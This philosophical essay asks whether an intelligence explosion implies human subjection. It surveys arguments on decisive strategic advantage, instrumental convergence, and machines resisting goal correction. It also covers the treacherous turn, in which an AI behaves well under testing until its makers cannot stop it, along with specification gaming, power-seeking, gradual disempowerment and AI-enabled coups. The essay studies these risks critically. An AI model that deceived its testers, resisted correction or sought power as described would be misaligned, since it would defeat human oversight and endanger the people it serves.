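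### How one system could get ahead of everyone

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) thought the first superintelligence would quite possibly have no rival. It would plan better than anyone else and would develop new technologies first, probably including weapons that could safely disarm a nuclear power. Its owners or the machine itself could copy it for little more than the price of the hardware. He also thought going from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days, which would give other projects little time to catch up.

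If such a system used its lead to end all serious opposition, it would become what Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* calls a superintelligent singleton, an agent that faces no significant intelligent rivals and can therefore decide global policy alone.

An intelligence explosion makes it easier for one project to pull far ahead of another, because faster growth turns the same head start into a larger gap in ability. Suppose two projects improve at the same rate and one is six months ahead. If ability doubles every two years, the leader is about 19% more capable than its rival. If ability doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. This assumes that the rival can't steal or copy the leader's work, since theft or copying would wipe out most of the lead.

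History offers some support for this view, though people disagree about how much. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter on decisive advantage, one participant pointed to the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, where a few hundred men defeated empires of millions. Others replied that disease also helped the Spaniards and that many local rebels joined them. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that a machine could recruit human allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a war and ending up in charge.

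The alignment researcher Paul Christiano was more sceptical. He pointed out that if a team with a billion-dollar budget became 10,000 times more productive, it would still have only a modest fraction of the world's output. He also thought others were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to get away with seizing theirs. But he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in ability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world.

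An intelligence explosion is fast by definition, but it needn't be a surprise. Surprise is harder to assume now than in 2014, since more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies have publicly warned governments about runaway self-improvement. Bostrom also assumes, as Betz spells out, that the system has both the cognitive and the physical means to control the Earth's resources. An explosion supplies the cognitive means, but the argument still has to explain how the system gets the physical means.

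### Indifference is enough

None of the five premises involves hostility. In *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares locate the danger in indifference rather than malice. Similarly, people who build a motorway where hedgehogs live have nothing against hedgehogs, but they want a road and have no reason to move it.

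Chalmers imagines a machine that values science and is neutral about human existence, and such a machine threatens people for the same reason. He thinks that even a machine that valued humans might not protect them if it valued them only as one kind of conscious or intelligent life. It might get more of what it valued by using the same matter to make other minds.

The economist Robin Hanson has argued that it matters more for machines to obey the law than to share human values, because obeying the law is how people get along with strangers. Chalmers replies that a machine much more powerful than people, with sufficiently different values, would have little incentive to obey human laws, and that its own laws might protect people no better than human laws protect ants.

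Indifference is dangerous only if the machine has some use for what people need, and Bostrom argues that almost any goal would give it one. A machine whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi could calculate more of them with more computers, which take matter and energy to build. A modest goal might not remove the danger. A machine whose goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them, check that there really were 32, check again, and then build better instruments for checking. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but the machine could continue because its goal gave it no other use for its resources.

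The machine would also have a reason to resist correction. If its goal is to calculate digits of pi and its designers change that goal, it will calculate fewer digits, so the change is a mistake by its present standards. Bostrom's reasoning also applies to good goals, and in his 2003 paper he used it to argue that a superintelligence with a friendly top goal would not deliberately abandon that goal. Whether goals survive repeated redesign is disputed.

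People who hold this view therefore need to assume little about the machine's goals, only that it has some and that human welfare isn't among them. They don't have to suppose that the machine or its makers are evil, or even that its goals are very ambitious.

But much of the case for premise 4, the premise about resources, assumes premise 2. Bostrom says that unlimited expansion may not be worthwhile for a machine that cannot expand easily or that faces competitors of similar power. The general claim that acquiring resources helps achieve most goals is also disputed. *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft paper that uses decision theory to examine agents with randomly selected desires, supports a bias toward preserving those desires and keeping options open, but not toward acquiring resources.

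### Why acceptable goals may be a small target

Under premise 3, somebody might still give the machine good goals. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued in 2012 that doing this before the machine became too capable for humans to control might be the only lasting solution. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) explain why they expect it to be hard.

They ask us to imagine an unstoppable genie who will come back in fifty years, demand a consistent set of moral principles, and enforce them exactly as stated, throughout the universe and for ever. If we tell the genie to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasant possible experience. If we tell it to minimise human suffering, it could painlessly kill everyone. If we tell it to satisfy people's desires, it may be easier for it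 to rewire everyone to want nothing except to lie on the ground, because people currently want incompatible things. A list of rules would also fail, because rules conflict and leave cases out.

On this account, human values have many parts, and leaving one out can ruin everything else. Bostrom gives a small-scale example in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book. Engineers give an AI the goal of making the project's sponsor happy. While the AI is weak, it does this by being helpful and earning money. Later it works out that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor happy more reliably.

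This seems a little dated now that chatbots can tell what people mean when they ask how to make their boss happy. A superintelligence would understand people's intentions even better. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that people could therefore avoid defining the goal in full by asking the machine to work out what they would want after long and careful thought.

That helps with the difficulty of writing goals down, but people would still have to build a machine that cared about the answer. A confidence trickster can understand what his victims want without caring whether they get it. *If Anyone Builds It* locates the difficulty in making a machine care, so its argument doesn't depend on a machine that takes instructions too literally. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current methods could give a superintelligence any of an enormous range of final goals, and that researchers find it hard to predict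 or shape which one. If that's right, a perfect definition of human values wouldn't help, because nobody would know how to make a machine adopt it.

Even if most possible goals are bad, it doesn't follow that the goal developers end up with will probably be bad. Most possible arrangements of aluminium don't fly, but aeroplanes do, because engineers don't choose arrangements at random. The rarity of good goals matters only in relation to developers' skill at achieving them. Muehlhauser and Helm show convincingly that good goals are rare if the machine enforces simple principles literally, but no thought experiment could show how skilled developers will be.

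Engineers also crashed many aeroplanes before they learned to build them well. A defender of the default view can accept the comparison but reply that an intelligence explosion may not give developers the chance to fail and try again.

### Why the first mistake might be the last

Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, quote Alan Turing's prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control. The quoted reasoning depends on machines being more capable than people, whether or not an explosion made them so. Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue that further factors could make the transfer of control sudden. One is computing overhang. When somebody finds a better way to build AI, the world may already have far more hardware than the new system needs, so its developers could run many copies at once.

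Faster AI progress leaves people less time to correct mistakes. Suppose people need three months to notice a fault in a system's goals, understand it and repair it. If a new generation of AI arrives every year, they can finish before the next one. If a new generation arrives every week, about thirteen generations will have built on the fault by then. People could still recover if they were able to shut everything down and start again. But if a system's lead gave it a decisive advantage, it could prevent the repair, and having the wrong goals would give it a reason to, so the mistake would be permanent.

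Bostrom argues that testing an AI before giving it any power would not reliably show whether it is safe, because of what he calls the treacherous turn. An AI with a goal its makers would never allow has a reason to behave well until they can no longer stop it, so we should expect good behaviour from friendly and unfriendly AIs alike. He imagines a world in which, for years, smarter cars have had fewer accidents and smarter military robots have done less accidental damage. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. The evidence supports this conclusion well, but the conclusion fails once an AI is clever enough to plan around its makers.

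Danaher objects that this limits what anyone can know about an AI. If good behaviour is never evidence of good intentions, no amount of testing could rule out a treacherous turn, and for all anyone knows a dangerous AI already exists and is hiding its abilities. He suspects that Bostrom would discount the possibility if there were plenty of reassuring evidence, but finds no such qualification in the chapter.

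Suppose we initially think a machine is equally likely to be friendly or deceptive, and that friendly machines always pass our tests. If deceptive machines always pass too, the odds are still even after a thousand passes. But if a deceptive machine gives itself away in one test out of a hundred, and the tests are independent, its chance of passing all thousand is about 1 in 23,000. Testing fails completely only against perfect deception, or against a machine whose slips all depend on the same thing, such as whether it has recognised the test.

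The explosion matters here too. If ability rises slowly, people will probably meet systems that try to deceive them and do it badly, and can learn from those failures. A fast enough rise could take machines from too simple to deceive anyone to too skilful to catch before people had learned much. The treacherous turn removes one source of reassurance, but any reason to think a particular machine is unfriendly has to come from premise 3.

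People who accept most of this reasoning can still disagree about what to do. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody should build superintelligence. Bostrom concluded in 2003 that people should build it "with great care, as soon as possible", because somebody would probably build it eventually and it could protect people from other dangers, such as nanotechnology weapons. Chalmers suggests a "cautious intelligence explosion", in which the first systems place a strong negative value on creating successors, so that people can study each generation before allowing the next. He says this is very far from foolproof. It would give people back some of the time an explosion takes away, if developers could reliably give machines that one value.

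### How many claims the argument makes

An argument with many premises can be weak even if each premise is likely. If someone thinks each of the five premises is 80% likely, given the ones before it, she should put the probability that all five are true at about 33%. If she thinks each is 95% likely, it should be about 77%. Two people who find every premise plausible can therefore disagree widely about how likely all five are to be true.

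Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, breaks Bostrom's argument into seven propositions, then adds an eighth that he thinks Bostrom implicitly accepts and a ninth of his own. Most of them concern the explosion or the power it brings:

- **Growth:** intelligence rises at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of doing so; a system that works on itself adds to that effort as it improves; any intelligent system will want to improve itself; and machines are easier to improve than brains.
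- **Power:** a system that is intelligent enough relative to others will have a decisive strategic advantage; an explosion is likely to take it that far; and exponential growth counts as such an explosion.
- **Goals:** a machine is unlikely to have goals that match human values.
- **Benthall's addition:** part of becoming more intelligent is becoming better at prediction.

The eight claims that he attributes to Bostrom reduce to roughly four, because the statement about effort mostly applies the growth equation and the three statements about power overlap heavily. The four are that machines are easy enough to improve, that something wants to improve them, that an intelligence explosion brings dominance, and that the dominant machine's goals don't match ours. The machine itself need not want improvement, since people could keep improving it.

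Benthall's list also doesn't explain why a machine that lacks human values, such as one that counts grains of sand, would hurt anyone. Danaher's reconstruction includes the missing step, that people are made of useful resources and depend on many more. With that step added, the argument has about five independent claims, and only one of them is about the machine's final goals.

Benthall challenges the growth claims. A self-improving system's intelligence grows exponentially if the difficulty of improvement stays constant, but difficulty might rise as the easy discoveries run out. In the simplest case, the system has no outside help, its effort equals its intelligence, and its intelligence starts at 1. If difficulty stays at 1, the growth equation is d*I*/d*t* = *I*, and intelligence reaches about 22,000 after ten units of time. If difficulty instead equals intelligence, the equation is d*I*/d*t*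 = *I*/*I* = 1, and intelligence reaches 11 in the same time.

Benthall then argues that prediction, which any intelligent system needs, is hard for a system to improve on its own. Suppose a system predicts by Bayesian inference, starting with a probability for each hypothesis and updating those probabilities as data come in. It can make the calculation more accurate only until it is exact, and faster only up to the limit of its hardware. It can't improve its starting probabilities intelligently without learning something from outside. Better data would help, but it has to get them from the world. He concludes that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who has access to data.

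The best reply is that we can infer little from a limit until we know how far away it is. Perfect Bayesian inference is infeasible for almost any realistic problem, so real systems have much room to improve their approximations. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to bring human intelligence close to the upper limit. He adds that even if intelligence rose only a little, a large increase in speed would produce some of the same effects.

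Benthall's argument also applies mainly to a program that rewrites itself in isolation. Recursive self-improvement also includes AI systems that design chips and run experiments, and Benthall admits that without a model of the environment, he can't say how hard it is to get hardware and data. His simple growth equation doesn't settle the matter either. If effort grew with the square of intelligence, perhaps because better machines attracted investment that paid for more copies, growth would be exponential again even with rising difficulty. Benthall says his argument isn't decisive. It gives a good reason not to assume an explosion, but it doesn't address the claim about goals.

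### Denying the premises one at a time

If there were no explosion and machines took a century to become superintelligent, people would have time to find and correct mistakes, and no project would be likely to get far ahead of the others. The claim that the first serious error is final would no longer hold. People could still lose control gradually if they kept handing decisions to machines whose goals they had never got right.

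If there is an explosion but no system gains a decisive strategic advantage, no single machine's goals determine the future. Muehlhauser and Helm mention that several AIs might explode at about the same time and compete for resources for years or decades, with consequences that might be even harder to predict. Machines that cared about people might protect them from machines that didn't. If none of them cared, people could lose the resources they depend on as the machines fought over them. The default argument therefore doesn't need to assume that one system gains a decisive advantage. It is enough that machines together have far more power than people and that none of the powerful ones is on the people's side.

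Denying the premise about goals has the largest effect, because it removes the reason to expect deaths. People might still lose control to a machine that treats them well, but calling that a disaster requires Sparrow's further premise about freedom.

A machine could also have a strange goal that gives it no reason to expand or defend itself, such as proving one theorem and then switching off. People would have little to fear from that machine, and the argument would no longer lead to either the deaths or the loss of control. This is little comfort if other developers are building machines with open-ended goals.

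Finally, the machine might gather resources without getting in people's way. The Earth is a tiny part of the solar system, and Bostrom expects the cost of reaching resources in space to fall steeply. A machine that took the asteroids and left the Earth alone would deprive people of most of their possible future, but nobody would have to die. Defenders of the default view reply that the machine would start on Earth, where its factories are, and that people who had built one superintelligence might build another to compete with it. The machine could prevent that without killing anyone, for example by taking away people's computers. Whether it would choose the gentler method depends on whether it places even a small value on human life, so premise 5 also depends partly on the machine's goals.

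## The view that an explosion and human subjection are separate matters

Some writers treat an intelligence explosion and human subjection as separate matters, because a person can accept that an explosion will happen and consistently deny any of the four premises that the default argument adds. Subjection here means that people lose the power to direct their common affairs, whether because a machine rules them or because they gradually lose control of decisions.

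To show that an intelligence explosion doesn't imply human subjection, we need only a consistent scenario in which the explosion happens and humans aren't subjected. The scenario can be unlikely, but it must include the explosion, and some of the scenarios below come close to leaving it out.

### An explosion made of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) describes an explosion in which no machine improves itself. In his slides for a workshop that year, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he argues that AI systems come from research and development, which is a collection of tasks, and that AI automates tasks. Automating AI research therefore leads to recursive improvement of the technology, and eventually to what he calls comprehensive AI services, a range of systems that can together do any task, including building new services.

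A laboratory might use one AI system to prepare training data, another to design chips, a third to look for bugs and a fourth to run tests. Each would get better every month because the others did. Even if none of them rewrote itself or had any aim beyond its current job, the laboratory as a whole could come to far exceed human ability. Drexler thinks this is the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, and that self-transforming agents have no natural role in it.

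Translation is one of his examples of a safe service. A superhuman translator would need to know an enormous amount about the world, because translating a contract or a joke requires understanding it. But the system would stop once it had produced the translation.

This story drops the premise that one system gains a decisive strategic advantage. That alone wouldn't keep people safe, since the services together would still have far more power than people. People stay in charge in his story because the services have bounded goals, which give them no reason to gather resources or resist being switched off. He argues from the orthogonality thesis that a superintelligent system could just as well have the goal of translating this page on this computer in the next minute, which conquering the world would not help it do.

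Drexler also argues that human oversight needn't slow the process down, because people can guide and monitor research from outside the loop, and basic research needs less supervision than systems that act on the world. Lermen's estimate of how much text automated researchers would produce suggests that the people monitoring it would have to rely on software to follow what was happening. Drexler expects services to check one another and thinks collusion between them would be fragile and easy to disrupt.

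He doesn't claim that such a world would be safe. Services could help someone build a dangerous agent or give bad actors new abilities, and he says the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in the whole system need further study. But his story shows that an explosion could leave people in charge, as long as the services stay bounded and their owners behave tolerably.

### Machines with no goals of their own

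Drexler's argument is mostly about how people organise AI systems. Chalmers considers a simpler possibility, a machine that answers questions or carries out specified tasks but has no goals of its own. Even if a single machine of this sort were far more capable than any rival, it would have no final goals that could be unacceptable or give it a reason to acquire resources.

Chalmers sets the possibility aside for three reasons. Such limited machines may be impossible to build, because the best path to high intelligence may be through general intelligence. If people can build them, their limits will also limit any explosion they take part in. He also thinks the approach is "likely to be unstable in the long run", because somebody will eventually make AI with capacities like ours, if only by emulating a brain, and then enhance it. He does see a case for building the limited machines first.

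Chalmers's remark about limits is the most serious problem for this story, because the story has no intelligence explosion if machines without goals can't reach superintelligence. But he says only that the explosion would be "correspondingly limited", and he doesn't argue that a machine needs goals to be good at chemistry or chip design.

The point about instability is weaker than it looks, because it only predicts that people will later build something else. Anyone who makes it accepts that an explosion could happen first without subjecting anyone. Drexler expects that if strongly self-modifying agents do appear, they will probably appear in a world that already has superintelligent-level services. People facing a newly built agent with bad goals would then have tools as capable as the agent. That is a much better position than the one people are in now, though it helps only if somebody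 has used those tools to prepare.

### Machines that keep the law

Robin Hanson accepts that the machines may have goals, even very strange ones, and still expects that people could live with such machines. In *Seek Peace, Not Values* (2010), a blog post replying to Chalmers, he argues that people fear machines with different values for the same reasons they fear foreigners.

Part of this fear is an inherited fear of strangers, which made sense when the ways of keeping peace worked only among people who knew one another. Trade, contracts and treaties now keep the peace between people who share very little. Another fear is that rich newcomers will outbid everyone else, for example for houses with a sea view. But if the newcomers prefer mountains, they will raise the price of a sea view less, so in this case different values help. Hanson takes the remaining fear, of war and theft, seriously,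 but says that people have reduced both by getting better at making commitments and monitoring one another, and hardly at all by coming to share values.

He also thinks that modest savings could support people whose labour had become worthless, provided property rights were secure. An explosion might strengthen this point, because if machine-driven growth doubled the value of investments every year, $1,000 would become more than $1 million in ten years.

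The argument depends mostly on the proviso about property rights. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson proposes to secure these rights by strictly enforcing retirement and bequest contracts, in which older generations pay younger ones to preserve certain loyalties. His journal article *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* (2012) likewise treats the conflict between people and machines as a common conflict between generations. Machines would rely on contracts with one another, so they would hesitate to break their contracts with people for fear that the whole system would break down.

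Hanson's story removes the default argument's premise that people stand in the machines' way. The machines still want resources, but they would lose more by damaging the law they all depend on than by leaving people alone. His story also requires that no machine have a decisive strategic advantage, because a machine that could overpower all the others together would have no reason to fear a court.

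In his later reply to commentators, Chalmers doubts that much more powerful machines would have a reason to obey human laws, and argues that people might have too little to offer them in payment. He points to what has happened between indigenous societies and invaders. This comparison weakens Hanson's argument about unravelling. The United States repeatedly broke treaties with Native American nations in the nineteenth century while its courts went on enforcing contracts between settlers, so a legal system can evidently exclude one group without collapsing for everyone else.

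Hanson wants people and machines to live intermingled and use the same institutions, so that no clear line separates those whose rights count from the rest. That would make exclusion harder, but a reader who commented on *Chalmers Reply #2* suggested two ways machines might harm people without excluding them or breaking a contract. Because oxygen corrodes metal and feeds fires, a hundred trillion machines might vote to remove it from the atmosphere, subsidise everyone then alive who needed it, and charge anyone born later the market price. The reader also thought that hyperinflation would wipe out people's savings.

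In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson's confidence also depends on machines becoming more powerful "gradually and peacefully", and respecting the law at each step. An intelligence explosion is not gradual. His story is still consistent with an explosion, since many machines could become more powerful together and keep their agreements throughout, but it assumes away much of what makes an explosion worrying. Hanson accepts that his approach might not work in every scenario, but he is probably right that it is far easier than proving that every future machine will have benign values.

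### Cleverness without reach

An explosion might also be narrower than people expect, if programming skill amplified itself without improving other abilities. Chalmers suspects that enough other abilities would improve with it to make the explosion interesting.

If only programming improved, the result wouldn't be superintelligence. A better test case is a machine that is superior at nearly all intellectual tasks but still has little power. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tries to explain how this could happen by separating intelligence from knowledge and from control. He defines control as the actions a system can take with its current permissions, tools and physical access.

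On his account, a fast catastrophe requires a series of conditions. There must be a superintelligent agent. It must already have the knowledge it needs or acquire it quickly, and then quickly use that knowledge to gain control over something dangerous. Knowledge and control together make it able to cause a catastrophe, and it must then misuse that ability. An explosion supplies the first condition, and the machine's goals become relevant at the last.

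Luuk concentrates on the time it takes to acquire knowledge. In his model, an agent chooses hypotheses to test, and a fraction *r* of them are productive. With probability β, which stands for its intelligence, the agent picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random. Its chance of picking a productive hypothesis is therefore

β + (1 − β)*r*.

Suppose one hypothesis in ten is productive. An agent with β = 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and an agent with β = 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, so the cleverer agent is about 4.8 times as fast. Its advantage grows as productive hypotheses become rarer, but it can never be more than nine times as fast (0.9/0.1). Each test takes the same time however clever the agent is. In Luuk's simulations, when a test took one unit of time, an agent that always chose perfectly needed 9.4 units, and when a test took 100 units, it needed 902.

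These results follow largely from how Luuk set up the model. An agent in it can use its intelligence to choose which experiment to run, but not to shorten an experiment, run a thousand at once, or find the answer in data already published. The ceiling of nine comes from setting the ordinary agent's intelligence at 0.1. When Luuk compared the superintelligent agent with much weaker ones, it was more than fifty times as fast in some runs.

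His point about permissions is more robust. Suppose a machine takes one day to solve a problem that takes people nine, and both must then wait ten days for approval. The machine takes 11 days in total and the people take 19, so its ninefold advantage shrinks to less than twofold. Luuk found the same pattern in a simulated digital environment, where adding mandatory approvals reduced the superintelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 to 2.8.

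So an explosion needn't bring a decisive strategic advantage if knowledge of the physical world comes slowly and people keep control of the permissions. Luuk concedes that this protection is weak where everything that matters is digital, because trial and error is fast there. It is also weak where a dangerous capability already exists and only a narrow barrier restricts access to it. And if Chalmers is right that a superintelligence could talk its way out of confinement, it could presumably also persuade people to grant it permissions.

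### Losing control with no explosion

People could also become subject to machines that never went through an explosion. The best-known argument for this is in Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, business or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power would do for them. Carlsmith gave a probability for each premise by 2070, assuming that the ones before it were true:

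1. People will be able to build such systems at an affordable cost (65%).
2. They will have strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but look attractive anyway (40%).
4. Some of the deployed systems will seek power in ways that do great damage, say more than $1 trillion worth (65%).
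5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product of these probabilities is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%, and Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) give this later figure in *Artificial Intelligence*, their survey of arguments for catastrophic risk.

None of Carlsmith's six premises involves self-improvement or requires the systems to be superintelligent, so his argument shows that an explosion isn't necessary for catastrophe. But his 5% estimate covers every way the next decades might go, including those in which AI improves itself very quickly, and those may account for much of the total. We therefore can't tell from it how likely catastrophe would be if we could rule out an explosion.

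Bales and colleagues suggest two ways machines could gain power without being superintelligent. Software is easy to copy, so moderately capable systems could become very numerous, and if they cooperated, their numbers might be enough. People could also hand power to AI systems because the systems are useful. For example, an army might give AI control of its drones.

The flaws that would make this dangerous don't depend on an explosion either. Bales and colleagues describe a program trained to play a boat-racing game by earning points, which learned to keep earning them by steering in circles instead of racing to win. Another program learned to collect shields in a world with monsters, and went on collecting them when there were no monsters. These failures are trivial, but in both cases a system far below human intelligence did something its designers hadn't intended.

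Carlsmith's argument concerns machines that seek power, but Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even if no machine seeks it. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If machines gradually take over these roles, these institutions will have less reason to serve people, and people will have less leverage over them. Each step may look sensible to the person who takes it, since a firm that keeps expensive human staff loses business to one that doesn't.

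Some states already get most of their income from oil instead of from taxing their citizens, and political scientists have long argued that this makes them less accountable. Norway shows that this outcome isn't inevitable, though it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. The argument about disempowerment similarly depends on what people do. It assumes that they will keep replacing one another with machines and won't secure their influence some other way. It also requires machines good enough to replace most people, but those machines needn't arrive quickly or disobey their owners.

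Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, with an accumulative one. In the accumulative case, AI causes many lesser harms, such as manipulation, insecurity and economic disruption, which interact and wear down a society's ability to recover. Eventually the society collapses after a shock it would once have survived. No single system has to be especially capable. This process leads to catastrophe more than to subjection, because a society that collapses needn't end up under the control of a machine or a human. But it too could happen if AI improved at a steady, unremarkable pace.

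### Where the two arguments meet

Bales and colleagues treat the two lines of thought separately. What they call the "Problem of Power-Seeking" is that AI systems may seek power, get it and use it disastrously. The "Singularity Hypothesis" is roughly the intelligence explosion claim.

An objection that defeats an argument for an explosion can leave the argument for human subjection intact. Bales and colleagues raise a doubt about Chalmers's proportionality thesis. One gain can be proportionate to another only if amounts of intelligence can be multiplied by a number, and perhaps intelligence can only be ranked. Geologists rank minerals by which scratches which. Diamond is 10 on that scale and apatite is 5, but diamond isn't twice as hard as apatite. If intelligence is like that, nobody can state the proportionality thesis, and Chalmers's derivation of an explosion fails. Carlsmith's argument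 would be unaffected, because it doesn't require multiplying intelligence by anything.

Objections to the power-seeking argument also don't necessarily count against an intelligence explosion. Bales and colleagues report that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel focuses on the goals future systems will actually have, which he argues human intentions and training methods will constrain. If those constraints work well, machines might never seek power, but an intelligence explosion could still occur.

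The survey finds two ways the arguments could be connected. A misaligned system might improve itself because greater ability would help it achieve its goals, in which case power-seeking would cause the explosion. Or people might start the process by trying to build better AI and end up with misaligned systems capable enough to take power, in which case the power-seeking would result from the explosion. Both causal links require misalignment, which doesn't follow from an explosion alone.

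### Competition and the drift towards agents

The stories about services and machines without goals face a common objection, that competition would turn tools into agents. A tool needs someone to use it and check its work. A firm whose AI negotiates with suppliers overnight will beat one whose AI can't act until a manager arrives in the morning.

Bales and colleagues cite Carlsmith's argument that systems with goals are well placed to carry out complex tasks in the real world. Developers may therefore build goals in deliberately, as the makers of Auto-GPT tried to do when they gave a language model internet access and set it to work as an assistant. Goals might also emerge unintentionally when developers train a system on complex tasks. Chalmers says that financial, intellectual and military competition may push developers to ignore constraints on what they build.

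Drexler disagrees about the most important decisions, arguing that competition gives people little incentive to transfer *strategic* decisions to AI, and that general-purpose agents offer no compelling value that services don't. His argument is plausible for rare decisions. If directors spend one day a quarter deciding what their company should do, and machines do everything else, keeping the directors slows the company very little. The argument is much less plausible in a war, where the side that stops to ask a human may lose its drones before it gets an answer.

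Events since 2019 have gone partly against Drexler. Luuk describes a rapid spread of agents that browse the web, call other software and run code on their own. Drexler's model allows agents as one kind of service, and an agent that books a flight and then stops is still bounded. But agents become less bounded as their assignments get longer and vaguer, as with "run this business".

The objection assumes competition, which is a premise about human conduct, so it doesn't show that an explosion implies subjection. If a treaty kept agents out of certain jobs and everyone obeyed it, Drexler's services could go on improving as fast as before. The objection does show that somebody would have to keep the services bounded, despite pressure to do otherwise. An explosion would probably increase that pressure, because a company that delays a month for safety checks falls further behind when its rivals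 are improving faster.

### Raising the odds without settling the outcome

An explosion could therefore make subjection more likely without guaranteeing it. Suppose, for example, that one new AI system in ten has a dangerous flaw, and that testers catch 90% of these flaws before release when development is slow but only 40% when it is fast. The chance that a given system is released with an uncaught flaw is then 1% (0.1 × 0.1) when development is slow and 6% (0.1 × 0.6) when it is fast.

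In this example, fast development makes each system six times as likely to be released with an uncaught flaw, although 94 systems in 100 are still fine and slow development can also produce a flawed one. If developers release twenty systems and the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one has an uncaught flaw is about 18% with slow development and about 71% with fast development. Proving only that an explosion is compatible with human control shows that the 71% figure is below 100%, which is not a reason to be less concerned.

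Speed alone does not explain the 6%, because the risk would be zero at either pace if no system had a flaw to begin with. Speed makes an existing danger worse, and in the default argument that danger comes from the machines' goals. Denying one premise at a time shows that the fear of subjection still depends on a premise about goals, power or human conduct, though an explosion may be a very good reason to take that premise more seriously.

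An explosion could lower the risk. Drexler thinks superintelligent-level systems could solve more control problems than they create. If AI testers also improved and caught 95% of the flaws, the chance of an uncaught flaw would fall to 0.5%, half the chance under slow development. Whether the catch rate rises or falls depends on how quickly the tools for finding flaws improve compared with the systems they test, and on whether anyone can trust the testers.

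## Concerns that depend on human conduct, economic arrangements or the moral status of machines

An intelligence explosion could go badly even if every machine did exactly what its owner wanted. An owner might want to rule the country, or might no longer need to pay human workers. The machines might suffer while they obeyed. Some people also fear that humans would have nothing worthwhile left to do, and a few think that machines would deserve to take our place.

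### Seizing power with obedient machines

People who want to seize a country have always needed soldiers who will shoot and officials who will carry out orders, and who can refuse. In August 1991, hard-line Soviet leaders sent tanks into Moscow, but their coup collapsed within three days, partly because special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power without so many willing helpers. A head of government could replace people who might refuse an illegal order with machines that obey only him. Somebody inside an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to himself before the army bought them. Or a group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to outplan everyone who tried to stop it. The argument runs:

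1. An intelligence explosion produces machines that plan and organise better than any person.
2. Those machines can also do the physical and official work that a takeover requires (*further premise about machine power*).
3. They obey whoever controls them (*further premise about machine goals*).
4. Only a few people control the most capable machines (*further premise about human arrangements*).
5. Some of those people try to seize power, and nobody stops them in time (*further premise about human conduct*).

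Premise 3 is about machine goals, but it assumes that the machines do what their owners want, which is the opposite of misalignment. If the machines ignored their owners, the owners couldn't use them to take over anything.

An explosion makes premise 4 more likely because it turns a short head start into a large lead, and premise 5 more likely because courts and legislatures would have little time to react. But people could still keep both from coming true. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping advanced AI available to many parties. If ten rival groups had equally capable machines, any group that attempted a coup would face opposition from the other nine.

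If everyone in control of the machines were decent, there would be no coup, but people would still live under somebody with unchecked power over them. Sparrow objects to even a kind master for this reason.

### The trade-off between misalignment and misuse

Machines that take over for themselves must be pursuing something their makers didn't intend, but plotters can use machines to carry out a coup only if the machines do what the plotters want. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) ask whether making a machine takeover less likely must therefore make misuse more likely.

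The philosopher Simon Friederich argues that alignment must make misuse likely, because a completely aligned machine by definition tries to do whatever its operators want, so they can use it to dominate everybody else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that alignment doesn't make misuse likely by definition, because the risk depends on whose goals the machine shares. If it serves only the staff of one company, it gives no weight to anyone outside the company. But if it serves everyone whose interests count morally, there is nobody outside the group for it to harm.

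They think it probably does so in practice, because of the methods developers use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict their preferences, then use its scores to adjust the original. The same method would work if the people comparing answers preferred loyalty to a dictator. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who can download and retrain a model can remove the refusals with a small amount of further training, whereas an ordinary user has to find wording that gets past them.

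It also matters whether a machine's goals change when its owner's do. Suppose a president takes office intending to uphold the constitution, and engineers give a machine the same aim. A year later he decides to cancel the election. A machine that has kept its original aim will refuse to help him, while one that always adopts his current aims will help. The first machine offers more protection against this president, but it will also keep any mistake the engineers made in setting its aim, and may resist when they try to correct it.

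Alignment can still be worthwhile despite this trade-off. Suppose better alignment cut the chance of a machine takeover from 10% to 2% but raised the chance of a coup from 1% to 5%. If the two never occurred together, the chance of either would fall from 11% to 7%. With different figures, the combined chance could rise, and nobody knows the real figures. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examined only a few methods, mostly on language models, and call their conclusion speculative.

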